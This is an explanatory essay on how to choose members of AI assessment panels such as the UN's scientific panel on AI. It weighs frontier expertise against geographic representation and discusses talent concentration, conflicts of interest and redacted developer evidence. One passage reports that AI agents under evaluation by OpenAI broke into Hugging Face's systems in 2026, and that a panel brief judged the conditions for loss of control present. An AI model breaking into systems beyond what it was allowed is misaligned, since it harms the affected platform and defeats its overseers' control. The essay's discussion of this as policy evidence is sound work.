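# Frontier expertise and global representation in choosing AI assessment panelists

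## What does an AI assessment panel do, and why is choosing its members difficult?

An AI assessment panel is a group of experts who review existing research on artificial intelligence and report to governments on what researchers know, what they dispute and what remains unknown. The panel runs no new experiments and makes no rules. For example, it might report that safety tests have become less reliable, but governments decide whether to demand better ones. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the newest of these panels, the UN General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

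The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in its first assessment that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. This is why governments want this service.

That body (the UN panel) has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. According to the UN panel's *FAQ*, its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a first short brief on September 21, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

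The International AI Safety Report, or Safety Report, is older and narrower. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, the government announced it at a summit in November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report covers the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Its writers control the text, and government-nominated advisers comment on it.

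The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, as Tony Oweke explained in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years.

### How a finding reaches a government

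The claim that AI systems can handle longer and longer software tasks began with a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, who measured programming tasks by how long they take a human professional. In the study, the length of task that AI agents (systems that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision) could complete at a given success rate had been doubling about every seven months for six years.

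The best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. These figures leave rather different impressions, and the Safety Report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used the more cautious one in its list of key developments, saying that agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour. Further in, the report warned that an 80% success rate probably falls short of what many professional settings require, and that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information. A minister who reads only the opening pages would not learn that "reliably" here allows for one failure in five.

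Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went for review to the government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make some of the systems under discussion. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", so they had the final say.

In July 2026 the UN panel similarly reported in its executive summary that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can accomplish had been doubling every four to seven months. It cited "one study" without naming it or giving a success rate. The wider range leads to quite different forecasts. Starting from the half-hour tasks in the Safety Report, systems need a little over six doublings to reach a 40-hour task. That takes about three years and eight months at seven months per doubling, but just over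 two years at four. The panel added that if the rate continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Saying "soon" requires judging which end of the range to take seriously and whether the trend will hold. Forty people put their names to that judgment, but only as a broad consensus, since the panel stated that no member was expected to endorse every point.

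A Reuters story, published by The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), carried a subheading about the doubling of "AI task complexity", a much broader claim than the finding about certain software tasks. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the UN panel offered the report as "a common scientific starting point for discussion" to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on July 6 and 7.

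With that kind of use, governments at least argue from the same facts. It is harder to point to a government that has changed a decision because of the doubling time. A government could use the figure to decide how often to review an AI rule, and it would choose a much shorter interval if the doubling time were four months rather than seven.

Most of the choices in this chain concern confidence, such as which success rate to print, how wide a range to give, and whether to write "soon". Panelists also choose among pieces of evidence. Bengio and colleagues cited another study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. The two results can both be true, since a system may pass well-defined tests and still slow an expert down. But panelists have to decide how much space to give each result, and a reader who saw only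 one would get a different idea of what AI can do.

An earlier and probably larger choice is what to ask about. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had addressed. The UN panel took on a much wider field, including education, agriculture and child safety, and no experiment could show which scope is correct.

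Even defining AI requires judgment. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the UN panel's definition leaves out the people who develop and train AI, and that policies based on it will repeat the omission. The objection is fair to the definition, which describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention developers. It is less convincing as a criticism of the whole report, which devotes a finding to how few actors have trained frontier models and attributes nearly all the leading ones to companies in the United States and China. Still, a critic could read the wording the 40 experts agreed on as political, and a panel with different members might have chosen other wording.

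### What counts as expertise, and what counts as representation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Frontier expertise is first-hand research knowledge of how people build such systems, test them or make them safe. Someone who has designed tests like the ones above has this expertise and would know why 50% and 80% give such different results. An eminent professor of technology law lacks it, as does an executive who has run an AI company without doing the research. Working for a frontier company isn't required, since universities and independent testing groups also study these systems, but it helps because developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues noted.

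Geographic representation is the spread of panelists across countries and regions. People who argue about it often mean different things, because there are at least three ways to count it, by nationality, by employer, and by nominator. The UN panel lists each member's nationality. The Safety Report lists each writer's employer and, for its advisory panel, the governments and international organizations that nominated the advisers.

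The same person can count toward different countries depending on whether panelists are classified by nationality or workplace. For example, a Kenyan citizen who moved to California for a doctorate and now does safety research at a company there would represent Kenya by nationality and the United States by workplace. If the Kenyan government nominated her, that would also show that Kenya trusts her, which can't be inferred from her nationality or her employer. She would still count as Kenyan by nationality if the government nominated someone else.

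Whether to judge a panel's representation by its members' workplaces, nationalities or nominating governments depends on the concern. If the concern is that nobody on the panel knows how a clinic in Nairobi uses AI, workplace is the better guide, and a Kenyan citizen working in California may not help much. If the concern is that governments will dismiss the panel as a group of outsiders, nationality may help more, and nomination perhaps more still. But a panelist who owes the seat to a government may find it harder to contradict that government. The UN General Assembly's resolution treated the three separately. It allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or the same affiliation, and asked only for "due consideration" of governments' nominees.

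### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The most widely used explanation for why a panel's membership matters, even when anyone can read the underlying research, comes from studies of environmental science. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise the credibility, salience and legitimacy of the information together. A companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), gives the fuller account.

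Credibility is whether users believe the science is sound. Salience is whether the assessment answers its users' questions when they can act on the answers. Legitimacy is whether users think the process was fair and took account of their interests and views. All three are perceptions, so the same document can be credible to one government and not to another. Most users can't check the science themselves, and Cash and colleagues observed that they judge credibility "by proxy", partly by who took part. They also judge legitimacy partly by who took part and who did not, so a panelist who reassures one reader about the science may make another suspicious of the process.

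An assessment needs a minimum of each quality, and having more of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience. It was meant for the governments that are parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty, but they had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to question how few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world it included.

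The claim most relevant to choosing panelists is that efforts to raise one quality can lower another. Adding participants to make the process fairer can reduce credibility by making the science look "tainted" by politics. It can also reduce salience if the wider group reframes the subject in a way that some of the audience can't use. Isolating the scientists protects their credibility, but decision makers no longer help choose the questions, and people who are left out may regard the process as unfair.

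Cash and colleagues also wrote that the three can rise together. In one of their examples, adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment dominated by northern scientists can improve the science by supplying missing knowledge. It can also bring in more relevant questions and give more countries a stake in the result. The framework allows for both outcomes but doesn't predict which one a given panel will get, and Cash and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no formula for balancing the three.

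The evidence was a review of earlier research, a series of workshops and four sets of case studies, on water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries. The forecasting cases show the mechanism most clearly. In the US-affiliated Pacific islands, a center set up in 1994 by American agencies and two local universities met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, asked what they needed to know, and fed local rainfall and river data into its models. Its users trusted the forecasts. Southern Africa had no such center. A research institute at Columbia University in New York took on part of the role but struggled as a foreign organization. The region's farmers received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

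This is suggestive, but the two regions differ in many other ways, and nobody tested the effect of changing an expert panel's membership. The Pacific center had a standing go-between rather than a committee with a seat for each island. Other researchers have since applied the framework to expert committees. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses it to study how committee design affects advice, with "quality" and "relevance" in place of credibility and salience.

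Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the UN panel's task as balancing only two qualities, scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and treats responsiveness to governments' priorities as part of legitimacy. There is some reason to keep that responsiveness, or salience, separate, because a panel could treat every government fairly and still spend its year on questions that none of them had asked.

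Choosing members for an AI panel is difficult because seats are scarce and people with frontier expertise are concentrated in two countries and a handful of employers. Members chosen purely for that expertise would quickly notice when a test result overstates a system's abilities, but governments elsewhere could reasonably ask who had picked the questions and whether people with a stake in the industry were grading their own work. A panel drawn from all the world's regions would be less open to that objection, and its members might know things about everyday AI use that nobody at a frontier company has reason to study. But with 40 seats and nearly 200 governments, each seat used to broaden representation is one fewer for someone who has trained or tested a frontier system, unless one person can offer both. A serious technical mistake would damage the panel's credibility everywhere, including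 in the countries that the broader membership was meant to win over. How severe this conflict is depends on how many people with frontier expertise come from or work in other regions, whether a panelist's background changes the panel's conclusions, and how much attention governments pay to who is on the panel.

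## How concentrated is frontier AI expertise?

How concentrated frontier AI expertise appears depends heavily on what one counts. The United States and China build nearly all the leading models, and a few companies account for most of them. The same two countries supply about three quarters of the authors at a top research conference, but China leads there, and the remaining quarter includes thousands of people. China has an outright majority when researchers are counted by where they first studied. All of these measures are proxies, because none directly counts the people who have trained, tested or secured a frontier system.

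### Who builds the models

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The latest edition's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives higher figures, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, probably because the underlying database keeps growing. Both sets of figures show about five American models for every three Chinese ones.

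Concentration by employer is more striking. Companies produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, or 91.6%, and universities working without a company produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. Adding Anthropic's seven and xAI's five brings the share to 57%. South Korea ranks third largely because LG's research arm produced four models.

The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

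- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognized benchmark (a standard test)
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

A model released last year has had little time to collect 5,000 citations, so most of the 2025 models must have qualified in other ways. The tests for cost and users favor rich companies, though a university group can still qualify with a small model that beats all others at some task. Epoch AI finds new models partly by following news coverage and the releases of key AI laboratories, and it may take months to add less prominent ones, so the first count for any year probably overrepresents famous developers.

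"Notable" is also a much broader label than "frontier". Epoch AI's *Records* defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top five by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) when it came out. Of the database's 3,731 models, 138 fit that definition, while 1,128 meet a test for notability. A count of frontier models alone would probably show even more concentration.

Sources differ in how they assign models to countries. Stanford HAI describes a rule under which a model belongs to every country where at least one author of its introductory paper has an institution, so one model can count twice. Epoch AI's own records use the country of the organization that developed the model. The United Kingdom's total of one seems odd under the first rule, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, unless Google's models were counted as American. A panel might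 want someone who trains Google's models in London, but the count would then place that person's expertise in the United States.

### Who publishes the research

Two of the main venues for machine-learning research are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Both are selective. ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,357 of 19,525 submissions this year, or 27%.

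Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author affiliations in China and 9,058 in the United States. South Korea and the United Kingdom follow with a little over 1,000 each, then Germany, Singapore, Canada and Australia. The top two countries are in the opposite order from the ranking by notable models, and countries with one notable model or none have hundreds of authors.

The research has spread unevenly, though. The Economist ranked countries by the number of lead authors at the same conference. China had 2,152 and the United States 1,810, while South Korea, Britain and Germany had between 210 and 244 each. India had 28. Brazil, Chile and Colombia had three each, and Kenya and South Africa had one each. These five are the only Latin American and African countries in the ranking, and together they had 11 of the roughly 5,800 lead authors.

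China's lead also shrinks or disappears among the most admired papers. ICLR presents most accepted papers as posters and gives a small minority, about 4%, a spoken slot. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) put Chinese institutions at about 40% of author affiliations on the posters but 30% on the spoken papers, and American institutions at the reverse. Citations show a similar American edge, but a narrowing one. China's share of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, while the American share fell from 64 to 46. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.)

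Each country's share also depends on how borders are drawn. *'Basically a Chinese racket'*, by Ling, reported an analysis of the 50 institutions that contributed most to ICLR 2026, which gave mainland China about 44% and the United States about 32%. Hong Kong had another 7.7%, and adding it would give China more than half. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, while *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, includes it in China. A top-50 ranking also leaves out countries whose researchers are spread across many smaller institutions.

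Companies produced six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 17 in 2021, even as their share of notable models grew. This is probably because company researchers now publish less of what they know, rather than because their expertise has declined.

The broadest measure is Stanford HAI's count of all English-language AI publications in computer science, about 258,000 in 2024. China accounted for 17.8%, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. The count is a weak guide to frontier expertise, though India's place ahead of the United States could be used to argue that AI expertise is already global. About 39% of the publications have no known country, and only about 34,000 concern generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Many of the rest are on older subjects such as computer vision and pattern recognition.

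### Where researchers studied and where they work

Papers have several authors and authors move, so it helps to track individual researchers. In *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors from their first degree to their current employer. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

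The gap is far wider by education, with 57% holding a first degree from China and 13% one from the United States. The United States makes up much of the difference through immigration. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Herald Economy news report on the study from Korea, counts 2,300 researchers who had moved to the United States from the country of their first degree and 155 who had left the United States. Its figures imply that about 1,250 people with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, slightly more than the 1,214 with American ones. The Economist also found the two groups nearly equal in its own sample of NeurIPS authors, at roughly 35% each.

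This matters for a panel that counts members by nationality, because the country where someone earned their first degree is a rough proxy for nationality. India accounted for 4% of the first degrees in the Carnegie sample, but only about 0.5% of the lead authors in The Economist's data worked there. A panel could therefore find an Indian citizen with frontier expertise fairly easily, though that person would probably live outside India.

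Researchers who emigrate also tend to stay abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had studied in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions, 41 of them at companies.

The Carnegie figures rely on career histories that researchers reported themselves on the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, and only about 40% of authors had complete ones (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 2022 edition also used a much smaller sample. Neither limitation seems large enough to explain a 14-point rise in China's share.

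A bigger worry is that conference authors are the wrong people to count. The Economist pointed out that Chinese academics often need top conference papers for promotion, whereas leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. It found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the share of American NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees, although the GPT-5 list also included designers and marketers. It also cited figures from the data firm Digital Science that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Few panels would appoint a student, so China's advantage is probably smaller among plausible candidates than among authors.

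Dividing by population changes the order again. Stanford HAI's dataset, which leaves out China, has about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in both Switzerland and Singapore, against 65 in the United States. Its definition is broad. It includes 11,100 people in Brazil and about 10,000 in Switzerland, yet Switzerland had 129 lead authors at NeurIPS and Brazil had three. The per-head figures are mainly useful for showing that a small country can have more than enough specialists to fill a seat. The United States is still a larger source of expertise than Switzerland, with 22 times as many AI authors and inventors in the dataset.

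### Filling 40 seats in proportion

These counts can be compared on one scale by using each to divide the UN panel's 40 seats among countries in strict proportion, although nobody proposes allocating the seats this way.

| Seats in proportion to | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| Where NeurIPS 2025 authors work | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| Where the same authors took their first degree | 5 | 23 | 12 |
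| All AI publications with a known country, 2024 | 5 | 12 | 23 |

The first row uses Stanford HAI's chapter, which lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models. South Korea gets two of the five seats that don't go to the United States or China, which leaves three for the rest of the world. If the same 40 seats were divided by employer, about 37 would go to people from companies, including eight from OpenAI.

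Using conference authors instead moves eight seats away from the United States, three to China and five to other countries. Of the ten seats outside the United States and China, continental Europe gets three, South Korea two, the United Kingdom and Singapore one each, and all remaining countries three between them. If the same people were counted by the country of their first degree, the United States would drop to five seats.

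Africa and Latin America do badly on every measure. Allocating seats by The Economist's count of lead authors would give the two continents less than a tenth of a seat between them. Even the tally of all publications would give sub-Saharan Africa only about half a seat and Latin America and the Caribbean about three quarters of one. The UN panel's limit of two members per nationality allows at most four American and Chinese members in total and leaves 36 seats for everyone else, far more than any row in the table would give them.

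### Which count fits which task

The conference figures are the better guide for a panel's main work, which is judging published research. A professor in Zurich or Singapore may be as able to spot a misleading test result as an engineer in San Francisco. In the Carnegie sample, about 2,600 of the 10,280 authors worked outside both the United States and China. Many would be too junior or too specialized, but that still leaves enough candidates for a panel that needs 15 or 20 good technical readers.

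The model count is more relevant when the panel has to judge what happens inside a developer, such as how a company trains a system or what it tests before release. Very few organizations outside the two countries do this work at the same scale. Some people at universities used to do it. Since 2014, Tsinghua and Stanford have each contributed to 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon to 25, but knowledge of how people trained models in 2019 goes out of date quickly. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) observed that many leading NeurIPS authors now hold posts at both a university and a major AI laboratory. These researchers are more promising panelists because they could bring some inside knowledge, but they would also have a conflict of interest.

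Expertise in testing and safety may be distributed differently from other frontier AI expertise. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* that Europe specializes in explainable AI, which tries to show why a system produces the output it does, and that European laboratories have a larger role in that field than their overall share would imply. If a panel will mainly consider whether anyone can verify that a system is safe, Europe probably deserves more seats than its one or two notable models suggest.

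Where researchers studied matters mainly for panels that limit seats by nationality, because such panels can appoint emigrants to meet their limits without giving up much expertise. This works well for India and China. It is harder to tell whether it works for most of Africa and Latin America, because the published breakdowns by first degree cover only the largest countries. A selection committee that wanted a Kenyan or Colombian with frontier expertise would have to search for individual candidates, probably in California as well as in Nairobi or Bogotá.

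## Why choose panelists for their frontier expertise?

Advocates of giving seats to frontier experts argue that a panel without them will be late or wrong. AI changes faster than journals can review papers about it, so a panel that waits for a settled literature will describe outdated systems. Much of the newest evidence comes from the companies that build the systems, and they decide what to release. Judging that evidence takes people who have trained or tested similar systems.

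Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They considered an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would build scientific consensus roughly as the IPCC does, and said it should choose "highly competent AI experts who work at the cutting edge". They also wanted broad geographic representation in its main decision-making bodies, but warned that this "may trade off against" the commission's ability to overcome scientific challenges and reach meaningful consensus.

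Ho and colleagues' reason was that the risks of advanced AI are uncertain and controversial, and that researchers have published relatively little about them. A recent IPCC assessment, they noted, had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. An AI panelist with an eccentric view has much less to argue against than a climate panelist does. The panel also has to fill more gaps with its members' own judgment, so it matters more who they are. Ho and colleagues also worried that if governments nominated the experts, an AI panel would have no established discipline to shield it from political interests.

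They offered this as reasoning and did not test it, so "may" is appropriate. Five of the 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI or had a contract with OpenAI, though that doesn't make them wrong. But if panelists rely more on their own judgment when there is little research, their interests also have more room to influence their conclusions.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, found the 19% slowdown among experienced programmers that the February 2026 Safety Report cited. That study tested AI tools from early 2025. In a second study late that year, METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, which led some developers to withhold tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. METR (2026)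 reported this problem the same month the Safety Report came out.

If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the study will understate the savings. Readers of the Safety Report therefore had a figure for tools that were about a year old, and newer data with a bias of unknown size. A panelist who had run such a trial would probably ask early which tasks the developers had left out, and an economist who runs field experiments might too. The example supports choosing people who know how to test AI more than choosing people who know how to build it.

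The prediction that a panel chosen for breadth will be late has been less accurate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident about two months later. Its members concluded that three conditions for losing control were all present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. They also distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents.

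To publish that quickly, the panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The UN panel includes Bengio and several other AI safety researchers, so the episode doesn't show how a panel with no frontier expertise would have coped. It does suggest that a panel can draw members from every region without being slow.

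Speed matters because of a dilemma the UN panel described in July. Governments need evidence to make good rules for AI, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may miss the chance to prevent harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A panel that takes this seriously has to assess evidence while it is still unclear, which is harder than summarizing a mature field.

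### What developers know but don't publish

Some of the relevant evidence never reaches a journal. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

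METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The published support for these conclusions is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing.

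The remaining public evidence is hard to interpret. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR considered two explanations for the difference: that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of how companies prepare models for tests, and a panelist without it could easily pick the number that best supported the draft.

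Unreleased models add to the difficulty. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He argued that someone who looked only at public models could still make a case that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump.

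*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

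The public wording was not false, but it would have given an assessment panel a poor idea of how close Anthropic was to its own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

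### Why a seat does not bring access

Appointing someone from Anthropic would help a panel less than it seems, because an employee bound by confidentiality can't show the other panelists what the company has kept private.

Anthropic recently held to this when a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted METR report. The company refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. An employee who sits on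 a UN panel in a personal capacity could hardly hand over what the employer has refused a parliamentary committee.

The employee could still bring judgment. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which measurements tend to mislead and which figures a developer must have on file. This knowledge helps a panel ask for the right data and notice when a company has answered a slightly different question. It may also stop colleagues from relying on a result that people in the field have stopped believing without saying so publicly.

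But a group has difficulty using judgment that rests on secret evidence. Suppose a draft describes progress as steady, and the panelist from the company knows of unpublished results that contradict it. The panelist can keep quiet, or can press for different wording without explaining why. If the panelist presses for the change, the other 39 have to take a colleague's word for it, and the final text has no source that a government could check. Relying on unpublished results in this way is hard to reconcile with the UN panel's mandate to synthesize existing research.

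METR got much more access at Anthropic without holding a seat on any panel or board. It had an agreement about what it could see, what the company could redact, and what it could say about the redactions. An assessment panel that wanted to know what happens inside developers would probably learn more from a similar agreement than from having several company employees as members. It would still need members who could understand the material, which is a good reason to choose them for their expertise.

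But such agreements depend on the companies' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier systems. In December, a minister said in a parliamentary answer, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. Both accounts can be true if testing is the usual practice but companies can opt out.

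### Whether experts have a stake in the findings

People with frontier expertise often work for, own shares in or hope to be hired by the companies whose systems they would assess. Any bias could go in either direction. An employee might play down a risk to avoid regulation, or exaggerate a capability to make the company look more valuable.

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members hold primary positions at big US technology firms. Their biographies in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* list posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the 40 lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. The four are citizens of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so a limit on members per nationality does not limit how many work for American companies.

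A job at such a company doesn't guarantee frontier expertise either. The Microsoft member leads an AI for Good laboratory in Kenya, and the Google DeepMind member leads AI research and healthcare innovation from Paris. Salesforce's chief scientist specializes in AI agents and generative AI. Only the Meta member's biography mentions frontier AI, in describing research on its alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and democratic governance. Biographies of two or three sentences leave out a good deal, but the panel may have accepted four members with an apparent conflict of interest, not all of whom know how companies train and test their strongest models.

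The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers can't see these disclosures. They found no declarations of individual members' interests in the July report. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues wrote that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted itemized declarations from every member, and a standing committee with rules for when a member must step aside.

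Other bodies differ in how much they publish. Tucker and colleagues described three approaches:

- The European Medicines Agency puts individual disclosure forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

The IPCC's example shows that a respected panel need not publish everything, provided that someone other than the member checks the form. For the UN panel, public declarations still seem the better choice, because they take little effort and the panel has had no time to build a record that might lead governments to trust a confidential process. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national academies, gives the practical reason: allegations of conflict or bias can undermine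 a report however competent its panel.

Money raises a separate problem. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is a significant admission about the funding, but it doesn't establish that a donor influenced any finding. One of these links is also on record elsewhere. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quoted a Guardian disclosure that the Omidyar Network had announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares. The disclosure did not give the size of the investment.

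Removing the four company employees would not end these ties or the panel's dependence on companies' data. Tucker and colleagues stressed this dependence, noting that the UN panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems but had based its claims about capabilities largely on evidence from developers or groups close to them. They also suspected that members' research interests, as distinct from their financial interests, had shaped the panel's priorities.

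Academics have interests too. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the roles of Bengio, who has chaired the Safety Report, joined the advisory board of a research funding program and led a project that the program funds. In April 2025 the British government also gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Its first reason was his position as chair of the report. Kahl objects that each role may be properly governed without anybody checking how the roles fit together. This is a fair concern about process, but it falls well short of showing that the money changed the report.

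The European Union has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars experts from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. The rule suits a panel that advises a regulator about particular companies. It may be too strict for a panel that only reviews research, because it could exclude the many leading researchers who hold posts at both a university and a company. Such a panel could instead publish its members' company ties and keep anyone with such ties from working on passages about their own employer.

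### Whether experts forecast better

Knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will be able to do in three years, or what it will do to schools and jobs. The most useful comparison comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other large-scale risks, along with 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams over several months.

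Some of the questions had answers by mid-2025, and the institute checked them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Three concerned how well the best AI system would score on a benchmark by then. The fourth was whether AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

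| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
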